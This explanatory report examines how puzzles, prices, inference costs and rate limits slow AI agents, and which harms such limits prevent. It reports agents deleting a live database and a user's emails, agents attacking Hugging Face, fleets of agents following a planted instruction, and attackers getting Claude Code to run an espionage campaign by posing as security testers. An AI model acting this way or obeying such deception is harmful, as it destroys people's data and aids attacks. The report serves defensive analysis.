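| Model | Correct answers | Model tokens per try | Model tokens per correct answer |
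|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 400 | About 1,100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28% | 400 | About 1,400 |
| o3 | 61% | 4,500 | About 7,400 |
| o3-mini | 57% | 4,800 | About 8,400 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37% | 5,000 | About 13,500 |

An attacker would choose a model that guesses quickly, even if it is often wrong. GPT-4o uses about an eighth as many model tokens per correct answer as o3-mini. Even a Gemma model small enough to run on a home computer solved 4% of the puzzles, and 9% when it was first shown many worked examples.

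The site could make every puzzle hard, but then honest agents would mostly fail as well. GPT-4o and o3-mini solved none of the hard sample puzzles, and o3 solved only 30%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's cheap models would probably do better. The site could instead block visitors after a few wrong answers, but it would have to count those answers by IP address or account, and the attacker can get more of both.

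### Proof-of-Agentness

Xu and Li designed Proof-of-Agentness to let services built for agents keep out simple scripts by requiring evidence that a language model took part. The cost to agents is a side effect, but it can still throttle them.

A program fills the blanks in a template with random names and figures to produce a technical report of about 800 words and a question about it. In one example, the report describes laboratory measurements of six substances, and the question is which of two receptors had the higher value for a particular measurement. The two relevant numbers are in the same paragraph, surrounded by many similar ones. Because the program generated the figures, it can calculate the answer without reading the text. Assembling a challenge and checking the reply took a third of a millisecond, so an attacker who abandons challenges wastes almost none of the site's computing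 time.

Eight language models, mostly small and fast, each received the same 100 challenges. They answered 772 of the 800 correctly (96.5%), with individual scores from 85% to 100%. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost two points because a safety filter blocked questions about food safety. Each challenge used an average of 1,647 tokens, of which the models wrote about 135.

Suppose a cheap model costs 10 cents per million model tokens read and 40 cents per million written, and an expensive one costs $5 and $25. A challenge then costs about 0.02 cents with the cheap model and 1.1 cents with the expensive one. A crawler that needs 500,000 passes would pay about $100 with the cheap model. That is over a thousand times the nine cents that the same number of Anubis passes would cost at difficulty 4, but most companies could still afford it.

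A script may not need a model. Xu and Li wrote two simple text-matching programs for comparison, and the better one answered 21% of the challenges correctly in about three milliseconds each. If the site allows unlimited tries, that program gets in after about five. Requiring three correct answers in a row would cut its chance to less than 1%. A typical model would still pass about 90% of the time, but at three times the cost. Xu and Li suggest discarding challenges that simple programs can solve.

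The test library had only 40 templates, so an attacker could also collect examples and pay once for a strong model to write a program for each template. Xu and Li accept that the library must stay secret and change regularly.

Researchers also tested whether a site can recognise agents from behaviour alone, such as clicks, scrolling and timing. In a study of 12 people and a few programs on one imitation shop, four classifiers were right 95.8% of the time on average. Recognising agents this way adds no work or expense for them, so it doesn't slow them unless the site also adds a limit.

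### Bought answers, reused passes and falling prices

An agent can easily forward a text puzzle to another solver. CaptchaClaw, which solves CAPTCHAs for agents, has advertised prices of $1.50 to $4.50 per 1,000, or 0.15 to 0.45 cents each. A similar service for word puzzles could charge less, because a correct answer would cost about 0.04 cents to produce at GPT-4o's success rate and the cheap model's assumed price.

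Some attackers would pay even less. Someone with a stolen API key spends another customer's money, much as a spammer with a hijacked computer uses another person's electricity. Someone with a flat-rate subscription pays nothing extra until they reach its limit. An attacker could also set up a website that gives the puzzles to visiting agents, so that the agents' owners pay for the answers.

How often a client can reuse a solved challenge matters as much as the challenge's price. Xu and Li point out that a client can solve one challenge with a model and then do the rest of its work with a script. If one pass covers 1,000 pages, a challenge that costs 0.02 cents adds only 0.00002 cents to each page, compared with about 0.015 cents for the proxy traffic. A challenge on every page would more than double the client's costs, but it would also make every honest agent read an extra 800 words per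 page.

If model prices fall, the site has to set longer or harder puzzles to impose the same cost. A puzzle would need about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, to cost one cent with the cheap model. Reading it with the expensive model would cost 50 cents. The attacker picks the cheapest model that works, so raising the attacker's cost raises it much more for anyone who hasn't set up their agent to do the same.

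A site might try to choose its puzzle according to the model behind an agent. *CAPTA* (2026) describes a way to identify that model from the agent's responses to a few challenges, and reports tests on four agents and seven models. But an agent can use a different model for the challenges than for the rest of its work.

### Who pays

When an agent spends a cent solving a puzzle, the money goes to the company that runs the model, and the website gets none of it. The agent could instead pay the cent to the site through a system such as pay per crawl or x402. Puzzles have the advantage of needing no wallet or billing account, but someone is already paying a bill for any agent that rents its model.

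Small developers' agents are more likely to run on weak models, which fail the puzzles more often. These developers may also be unable to afford puzzles for their own websites. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that generating puzzles costs too much for small sites, and they expect large companies, perhaps the AI developers themselves, to provide them as a service. A company that sold both the puzzles and the model tokens to solve them would profit from harder puzzles.

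The puzzles also use electricity on both sides for work that nobody needs. Kumar and colleagues suggest that future puzzles could require useful computation, but they haven't built any. Building them would be difficult because the site must already know the answer or be able to check it with little computation.

### What is in use

Kumar and colleagues tested their puzzles only in experiments, as did Xu and Li. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested *aCAPTCHA* only in experiments. This earlier prototype gives an agent 15 seconds to answer a question on each of three linked texts, which is too little time for a person. They report that Claude Code kept within the time limit in 18 of 20 sessions. However, they recorded only 47 of the 60 possible rounds, so at least seven sessions ended early, some because of wrong answers. They simulated human response times instead of measuring them.

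The puzzles that companies have deployed are simpler. Secilmis's *Prove You Are a Robot* describes one that Browser Use, a maker of software for browser agents, set for agents signing up. It was a school mathematics problem with the numbers in a random language and stray symbols scattered through the text. Commenters in the Hacker News thread *Prove you are a robot* reported that Claude Code refused to process it and that Gemma 4 went into an endless loop.

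An agent that answered correctly received an API key it could reuse, according to Browser Use's documentation. The puzzle therefore made an account harder to get without adding work to each action. By August 2026 the company had retired the puzzle and was telling users to create a key themselves and give it to their agent, with payment through x402 as an alternative.

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents. According to a copy of its instructions on LM Studio, an agent may have to solve a mathematics problem before its post becomes visible, though trusted agents are exempt. ClawHub's *Moltbook Verification Solver* add-on solves these problems automatically. Xu and colleagues examined five open-source puzzles of this general kind and concluded that a ten-line script could solve each one without a language model.

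## How far does the cost of running a model limit what agents do?

Somebody has to pay for the model tokens an agent uses, so inference cost, the cost of running a trained model, limits agents even on sites that have no throttle or proof-of-work puzzle. But nobody designed this cost as a safeguard, and it changes whenever a provider changes its prices.

### The cost of one task

An agent's bill depends on how many steps it takes, how much text the model reads and writes at each step, how much of that text the provider has cached, and how often the agent has to start again.

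Suppose, as before, that each step adds 2,000 model tokens to an agent's history and the agent sends the whole history to the model every time. Over 50 steps the model reads 2.55 million tokens, but only 100,000 of them are new. Suppose also that the model writes 500 tokens a step, 25,000 in total, and that the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. Willison (2026) gives prices of $0.20 and $1.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model of that generation.

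| Part of the bill | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| New input (100,000 model tokens) | $0.40 | $0.02 |
| Cached input (2.45 million) | $0.98 | $0.05 |
| Output (25,000) | $0.50 | $0.03 |
| Total | $1.88 | $0.10 |
| Total without caching | $10.70 | $0.54 |

More than half of the $1.88 pays for text the model has already processed. That share grows as the task gets longer, so 100 steps on Opus cost $5.76, three times as much as 50 steps.

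Failed attempts raise the cost of each success. If Opus completes this task in 80% of attempts and Luna in 40%, a success costs an average of $2.35 with Opus and 25 cents with Luna, provided the operator can recognise failures for free. If a person has to check every result at a cost of $2, the averages rise to $4.85 for Opus and $5.25 for Luna, so Opus becomes the cheaper choice even though it costs more per attempt.

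Measured costs are of the same order of magnitude. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in Luna's family, cost $1.04 per benchmark task, about a third as much as Claude Fable 5. Luna cost 80% less than Sol, or about 21 cents per task. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by another 80% on 30 July (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026), which would bring the same task down to about four cents. Luna was also only slightly worse than Sol at programming, scoring 75 to Sol's 80 on an index of coding tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models.

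### When an attempt pays

Many of the things people might use agents for are gambles, such as applying for a grant or looking for a flaw in a program. If a success is worth *v*, each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and an attempt costs *c*, then an attempt pays on average when

*v* × *q* > *c*, or equivalently when *v* > *c*/*q*.

If an attempt costs $1 and has a 0.1% chance of success, the prize must exceed $1,000 for the attempt to be profitable on average. At ten cents an attempt, that threshold falls to $100. Any surcharge for accounts or proxies adds to the cost per attempt, *c*, and raises the threshold.

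The rule describes an average, and an operator with little money may run out before the first success. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, there is a 5% chance that 3,000 attempts will all fail. Those attempts cost $3,000 at a dollar each and $300 at ten cents each, so a lower price also lets poorer operators take the risk.

The threshold depends heavily on how much work the agent does per attempt. The spammers in Laurie and Clayton's paper made about three sales per 100,000 emails. At that rate, an agent that spent ten cents on each email would have to earn more than $3,300 per sale to cover its spending. But if Luna only read 1,000 model tokens about the recipient and wrote 300, an email would cost 0.056 cents, and a sale would have to bring in $19, well below the $50 that a mortgage lead was worth. The cost of the model would therefore not stop a spammer from adding a personal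 paragraph to each email, but it would stop one from researching every recipient at length, unless the research made sales far more likely.

### What a budget withholds

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom measured what a fixed budget buys on very hard problems. They chose 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026, and gave each of five AI models one attempt per conjecture. An attempt ended after $300 or 72 hours. The model had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, so nobody had to judge the answers.

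A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, one for $218 and the other for $247, and the other models solved none. The whole run with Astra cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. By the break-even rule, the run was worthwhile for anyone who valued each solution at more than that.

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. These weren't systematic, but they give some idea of what a smaller budget would have achieved. Astra solved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts, for $47 to $271 each, and the other in all four, for $154 to $249 each. Only two of those ten attempts would have finished under a $100 cap. If the results are typical, a run over all 68 conjectures with that cap would have cost $6,800 and produced a third of a solution on average. That is about $20,000 per solution, twice the price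 with a budget three times as large.

With more spending, Astra solved three more conjectures, but at a much higher price. The attempts that solved them cost between $363 and $1,384 each. All attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost about $200,000, though part of that went on solving the same conjectures again. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining conjectures, produced nothing. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. A better model may be as good an explanation for those solutions as a bigger budget.

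OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices at the time of the experiment, so the test program tracked spending at a cheaper model's prices. When Astra had really spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 remaining. Adamczewski and Bloom counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, but they note that Astra might have paced itself differently if the tool had used those prices.

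The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested agents with different budgets, measured in tokens rather than dollars. About 8% of the tasks in its own tests were solved only by agents with 10 million tokens or more, and some took 50 million. On public software engineering tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

Extra budget used to make little difference, because agents lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, AISI has found that recent models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger in cybersecurity tests. A tight cap therefore limits agents more than it did a few years ago. The Decoder reports that more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and hardly at all where feedback is missing or late.

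The hardest of these tests is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI thinks performance would still improve with more tokens.

At Opus 5.5's list price, 100 million input tokens would cost about $40 if nearly all were cached and $400 if none were. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens, which would cost $1 to $10, when it estimates how long a task they can handle. An operator willing to spend a few hundred dollars may therefore get much more from a model than those estimates suggest.

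### Why measures of the price disagree

Everyone who has measured the price of AI over several years has found that it fell, but their estimates of the yearly drop range from less than 50% to nearly 100%.

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of the research institute Epoch AI published one of the fastest estimates of the decline in cost in September 2026. They took several levels of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found the cheapest model that reached each level at each date. Their cost figures account for the number of tokens each model needed. The cost fell by 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 reached one of these levels on a set of doctoral science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later Luna reached the same level for 0.04 cents a question.

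*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also measured the cost of reaching a given score, and found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. That is close to the tenfold fall that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed in a passage quoted by Willison (2025).

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figure is lower. The earlier analysis compared prices per token, which does not account for the growing number of tokens that recent models use. It also included 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and covered far fewer models.

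In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated that the average price per token across the whole market, for models of equal quality, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a wide margin of error (10% to 59%). The fall came entirely from new models that were more capable than older ones but cost about the same. Sellers barely changed the prices of existing models, so an operator who kept the same model saved only about 7% a year.

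| Estimate | What it follows | Cost after a year of a task that costs $1 now | Prize needed at a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Average price per token at equal quality | 60 cents | $600 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given test score | 10 to 20 cents | $100 to $200 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given test score | About 8 cents | About $77 |

The first row holds the number of tokens per task constant, but newer models often need fewer. Epoch AI found that reaching about 27% on a hard mathematics test took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Because the newer model's price per token was higher, the cost fell only about threefold.

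The rates in the lower rows are the relevant ones for an operator who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. But they come from tests that developers may train models specifically to do well on. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that costs fell more slowly on tests with randomised questions, which are harder to train for.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but failed. In November 2026, Zhu withdrew the result reported in the first version of the paper. The number of tokens each model used per task came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. One of the three resulting estimates shows a fall in price and two show a rise, but all are too uncertain to rule out the opposite. They also include only 14 of the 87 models that set Emberson and Roodman's prices, so they can't confirm or refute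 the 13-fold fall.

There are signs that the fall in prices is slowing. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, though the cut in Luna's price came at the end of that period. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a level of performance falls by 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when a model first reaches it, but by 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. This may be because sellers charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, although the study didn't test this explanation.

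### Yesterday's capability and today's best model

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, points out that a fixed score has a price only once some model can reach it, so falling prices apply only to abilities already on the market. People who want the best available model face rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on their tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were bigger and wrote out longer reasoning. On the science questions, about half of the apparent progress was associated with higher spending.

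Long tasks add to this cost. AISI compared the time a human expert needs for a task with the number of tokens an agent uses on it, across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. A working week is about 40 hours, so a one-week task may take an agent 1,000 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, though it takes a human only 40 times as long. Rereading the history at every step could explain this growth.

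At Opus 5.5's prices, a billion input tokens cost about $400 if nearly all are cached and $4,000 if none are. A company might gladly pay that for a week of an engineer's work, but a gamble with a 1% chance of success would need a prize of $40,000 to $400,000 to break even.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, disputes that long tasks are becoming unaffordable. It found that the length of task models could complete grew about as fast with spending capped at between 1/4 and 1/32 of what a person would cost as it did without a cap. The successes may be unrepresentative, because models complete few long tasks, and those are probably the cheaper ones. Redwood replies that only successes extend what models can do, so only their cost matters. This is fair if an operator can predict which tasks will succeed. Otherwise the operator also has to pay for the failures, as in the Erdős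 tests, where 66 of Astra's 68 attempts used up the full $300 or, in one case, needed more.

### When the operator hardly pays

Inference cost limits agents only if their operator pays for each token. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it on their own hardware. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 most of the best-value models at low and middle prices were open-weight, while closed models had most of the highest scores. By November 2026 Willison was running a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on a laptop.

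Suppose a laptop runs a model at 20 tokens a second and uses 60 watts. The 50-step task would take about 25 minutes, including the time to read new input, and use half a cent of electricity, compared with ten cents for Luna. But the laptop could do fewer than 60 such tasks a day. Its owner is limited less by the price of each task than by something like a concurrency limit, and has to buy another computer to raise it. The laptop's model is also weaker, so more attempts may fail.

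A thief with a stolen API key pays nothing, so by the break-even rule any chance of success would justify an attempt. The thief can keep trying only until the owner notices or the account reaches its spending cap. At ten cents a task, the monthly cap allows 1,000 tasks on OpenAI's lowest paid tier and 2 million on its highest. Budgets that operators set for their own agents therefore also limit what a thief can do with their keys.

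An operator who uses free tiers pays for accounts instead of for the model. If a free account allowed 20 tasks a day and lasted five days, verifying it by phone at the American price of 26 cents would add about a quarter of a cent per task. That is a fortieth of Luna's price in the example, though free tiers may offer weaker models or block access by programs.

Even an operator who pays full price can lower the cost per action by having the model write a script that performs many actions. Suppose Opus writes and tests a crawler in the 50 steps from the example, for $1.88, and the crawler then copies a million pages. Sending that much data through residential proxies costs $150, so the model accounts for about 1% of the bill. Having a model read every page, at about 12,500 tokens each, would cost $2,500 with Luna and $50,000 with Opus.

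Inference cost therefore limits work that needs judgement at every step, such as replying to people, much more than it limits work that a program can repeat.

### Chips, electricity and total use

The world's chips can run only so many agents at once, however little each task costs. When demand exceeds that capacity, providers can raise prices or tighten customers' limits. Higher prices would first drive out the uses worth least per token. A shortage could therefore hold back mass-produced spam while barely affecting a thief with a valuable target. It would not affect people who already own their hardware.

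There were signs of scarcity in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports steep rises in the prices of energy and computing hardware. Its article *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* notes that the faster version of OpenAI's best model was becoming more expensive while the smaller models became much cheaper.

Companies are also adding computing capacity quickly. Alphabet alone plans to invest $195 to $205 billion in 2026, partly in data centres, according to Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*. Newer chips also deliver more computation per dollar. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much as the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016.

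The number of agents could grow even if the number of chips did not. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given test score about threefold each year. If that holds for agents' work, the same chips could run three times as many equally capable agents after one year and nine times as many after two. But people may use the savings to run more capable agents that need more computation, and then the number would grow more slowly.

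Altman also claimed that "lower prices lead to much more use". He sells the product, and the quoted passage gives no figures for use. The break-even rule suggests why he may be right. For example, there might be 100 opportunities worth at least $1,000 each and 1,000 worth at least $100. At a 0.1% chance of success, cutting the cost of an attempt from $1 to ten cents makes ten times as many opportunities worth trying. Trying each of them once would still cost $100 in total. If more than 1,000 opportunities are worth at least $100, the price cut increases total spending.

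The available data fit this pattern but don't prove it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose, because larger models and longer reasoning offset the falling price of tokens. Clubic reports that Gartner, a market research company, expects the inference cost of a process that relies on agents to rise more than fivefold by 2028, even as efficiency improves further.

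Zhu has some evidence of what buyers chose among 56 models on the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025. The quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 86% over a year with all models weighted equally, and by about 95% with models weighted by use. Use was therefore concentrated on the models that gave buyers more for their money. These figures don't measure how much the lower prices increased total use, because customers who already planned to run agents may simply have moved to cheaper models.

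## Which harms does slowing agents prevent?

Throttles, prices and inference costs all reduce how many actions agents take. This reduces harm that grows with the number of actions. For example, a spammer who sends half as many messages does roughly half as much damage. But it may not prevent harm that takes only one action, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records.

If an agent keeps doing something harmful until somebody notices and stops it,

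damage = rate × time to detection × harm per action.

Suppose a faulty agent takes ten actions a second and its owner notices after ten minutes. By then it has taken 10 × 600 = 6,000 actions. At one action a minute, it would have taken ten. But if the owner runs 1,000 agents with the same fault and limits each to one action a minute, they take 10,000 actions in those ten minutes, more than the single fast agent. An owner of many agents therefore needs a limit on their total actions as well as on each agent's.

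Total activity can also be large when no single agent is very active. According to METR (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That is about 58 per agent.

The relation assumes that detection takes the same time however fast the agent acts, which is true if somebody checks the logs every morning. But if the owner notices only after 50 customers have complained, slowing the agent delays the complaints without reducing the damage.

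### Spam, scraping and overload

Slowing agents works best against harms that come from volume. Overload often has a threshold. A server that can answer 100 requests a second keeps up with 90 but builds up a queue at 110, so a small reduction in traffic may remove the whole problem.

Spam and mass account creation shrink roughly in proportion to the rate, but a slower scraper still copies the same pages eventually. Ten million pages take about four days at 28 requests a second and 41 days at a tenth of that rate. Slowing the crawl helps a site with struggling servers but does little for one that wants to sell its archive. At kernel.org, load was the main problem because the site gives its whole history away anyway.

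Rate limits also stop agents that get stuck. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of agents that operate web pages, describes them as particularly effective against pages that trap an agent in an endless reload loop.

### One deletion, payment or leak

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, mentions two cases that users described on X. In one, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. In the other, Meta's alignment director watched her OpenClaw agent delete all her emails.

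A limit of one action a minute can't stop an agent from deleting a database with a single command. It might save most of an inbox if the agent deletes emails one at a time, because an owner who stopped it after ten minutes would lose only ten emails. Whether a rate limit helps can depend on the tools the agent has. An operator could remove the bulk-delete command and cap the number of single deletions.

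For payments, the operator can limit the value of each action. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes that a customer-service agent should need a person's approval for any action above a set ceiling, however confident the model is. But a ceiling on each action doesn't limit the total. If the ceiling is $100, an agent that makes ten $99 refunds a second for ten minutes pays out $594,000 without anyone's approval. A second limit of $5,000 a day on all refunds would stop it after 50 refunds.

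*RATION* (2026), a proposed access-control system for agents, uses both kinds of limit. A language model reads the user's request and extracts any limit on a single call and any limit on the number of calls or their combined value. From "buy three tickets for at most $80 each", it should extract a maximum price of $80 per ticket and a total of three tickets. The model is instructed not to add restrictions that the user didn't state, so this step doesn't protect someone who forgets to set a limit.

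Leaks are harder to limit by value. An agent can send a whole customer list in one message, and the company may not have agreed on how much that would cost.

### Slow activity that stays under the limit

An attacker who takes one action an hour reaches 6,000 actions after 250 days, as many as the fast agent took in ten minutes, and can choose each one with more care. A limit low enough to stop this would also stop nearly every honest user.

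Rate limits can miss an attacker whose accounts each do little. The Moonshot accounts that Anthropic accused of copying Claude made only about six exchanges a day each. A weekly quota can catch activity that a per-minute limit misses, but only if an attacker's account does more in a week than an ordinary customer's.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

A single attack can combine all of these harms. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six critical points in each attack.

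Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak. A day later it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". An attacker making 2,000 requests a second would make 1.2 million in ten minutes, compared with 1,200 at two a second. An ordinary rate limit would not block the corrected speed, since even Anthropic's lowest standard tier for Opus 5.5 now allows about 67 requests a second.

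A stricter limit would probably have reduced the number of organisations the group could attack at once. It would have done less to protect organisations the group had already entered. In Anthropic's example of a data theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. If a throttle had made Claude ten times slower, the theft would have taken about one to three days. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, so even the slower theft could have finished within those ten days.

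The group may also have continued more quietly afterwards. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams for sustained operations. Those teams could steal documents a few at a time without making many requests to any AI model.

Outsiders could check little of this. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no technical traces that defenders could search for, and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard hacking tools. Both are quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

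Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared technical traces privately. He also told CyberScoop that people had built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part. He estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI, so AI let a few people do the work of several more. That gain is large but much smaller than the first figure for requests suggested. The logged activity was mostly between nine and six, with none at weekends, so a check for accounts that run around the clock would have missed the campaign.

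Later cases suggest the method has spread. Anthropic (2026) describes a hacktivist with stolen API keys, several people seeking money, and a state spy, each of whom attacked multiple victims on a scale that a year earlier had required many skilled operators.

### Limits on a whole fleet

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a company whose agents buy supplies. Each agent had a rate limit and could spend up to $50,000 per purchase. The company was willing to risk $250,000 a day in losses it couldn't recover. Then a price alert briefly made every agent 100 times as likely to buy, so 50 agents proposed about 125 purchases instead of the usual one or two.

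All the purchases were within the agents' individual limits. The table shows the average unrecoverable loss across 300 runs, converted to dollars, and what happened when the agents shared one budget.

| Agents | Loss with separate limits | Loss with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within $250,000 | About $120,000 |
| 50 | $600,000 | About $120,000 |
| 200 | $2.4 million | About $120,000 |
| 1,000 | $12 million | About $120,000 |

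The shared budget resembles the one an operator can give a group of sub-agents, but it counts possible losses instead of model tokens. Before each purchase, the system reserved 52% of the price, an amount that the loss would exceed only one time in 20. The $250,000 budget therefore ran out after about $480,000 of purchases. On average, the company lost a quarter of the purchase total, or about $120,000.

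Stopping the agents after the losses appeared worked less well. A circuit breaker that detected losses without delay let the total reach 1.03 times the company's limit. With a delay as long as the burst of buying, the total reached 2.2 times the limit, almost as bad as having no breaker.

The shared budget also blocked legitimate purchases. It let through all the routine purchases before the alert but only 14% of those during it, and after the alert ordinary purchases had to wait until the budget reset. Letting a person approve up to 50 further actions per period brought ordinary purchasing back to 93%, at an additional risk of $75,000. An attacker who spread a campaign over three budget periods still got 72% of it through.

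These results come from a simulation whose designer chose the losses. In another version, the alert also made purchases harder to cancel, so the company recovered only 25% of their value instead of 75%. The system didn't account for this, and losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs.

The assumption that agents act together has better support. Mohammadi examined recorded security tests in which agents with different tasks met the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents took the same outside action. Agents in a fleet built on one model may well all make the same mistake at once, so the owner can't rely on most of them behaving normally while a few fail.

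Reid and colleagues recommend capping how many sub-agents can run at once and their combined requests. They also recommend that agents shut down after a set time, because a sub-agent can keep working after somebody has stopped the agent that started it. Caps on sub-agents and requests are easiest to set within one company. When agents from many companies meet, as in an online marketplace, only the marketplace's operator can see the total across companies.

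### Delays and approvals for irreversible actions

A delay gives people time to cancel an action before it takes effect. If it lasts *d* and detection takes *T*, then

damage = rate × (*T* − *d*) × harm per action,

or nothing if *d* is longer than *T*. With a 15-minute delay, the owner who notices after ten minutes can cancel all 6,000 actions. If noticing takes an hour, 27,000 actions have already taken effect, and the owner can cancel only the last 9,000.

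A delay slows an agent that needs the result of each step before starting the next, but unlike a rate limit, it doesn't reduce how many independent actions an agent can take in a day. A 15-minute delay at each of 50 dependent steps adds 12.5 hours, so it makes sense to delay only the actions that are hard to reverse.

Reid and colleagues propose a cooling-off period before deals between companies' agents become final. In their example, a buyer mistakenly authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to spend more than $10,000. A cooling-off period would let the buyer cancel the deal. Reid and colleagues also suggest delays in markets where many agents react to the same price, to give people time to intervene before the reactions amplify one another.

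National cyber agencies go further and recommend approval in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, which CISA (2026) released on 1 May. It recommends rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks, but human approval before high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The guidance also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. This is sensible because deleting logs makes an agent's other actions harder to detect.

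Approvals create a new bottleneck. If 1,000 agents each ask for one approval an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to check, the company needs more than eight people doing nothing else. Reviewers who face too many requests start to approve them by reflex. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend setting a maximum workload per reviewer, slowing or pausing agents when requests exceed it, and letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions.

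### Defenders and ordinary users

The same limits slow people trying to stop an attack. If a security team has to disconnect 5,000 infected computers, an agent can finish in under nine minutes at ten a second but needs three and a half days at one a minute. Limits also slow investigators, who have a lot to read. Anthropic's team used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign, and OpenAI gave Redwood Research "unusually high rate limits" so it could work quickly through more than a thousand records of agents' activity.

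Limits also slow ordinary users. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that quotas and throttles keep services available but reduce the quality of agents' work, and that coordinating them across many agents and tools remains an open problem. *Mind the Web* suggests setting quotas for each task, so that an agent asked to summarise one page couldn't post comments elsewhere. But it warns that strict limits can interrupt legitimate tasks that involve exploration or many steps, where the number of actions is hard to predict.

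A provider could exempt defenders from its limits, but attackers would claim the exemption too. The operators of the espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. An exemption therefore has to depend on who the customer is, as it did for Redwood, and not on what they tell the model. But a small company that has just discovered a break-in may not have time to prove who it is.
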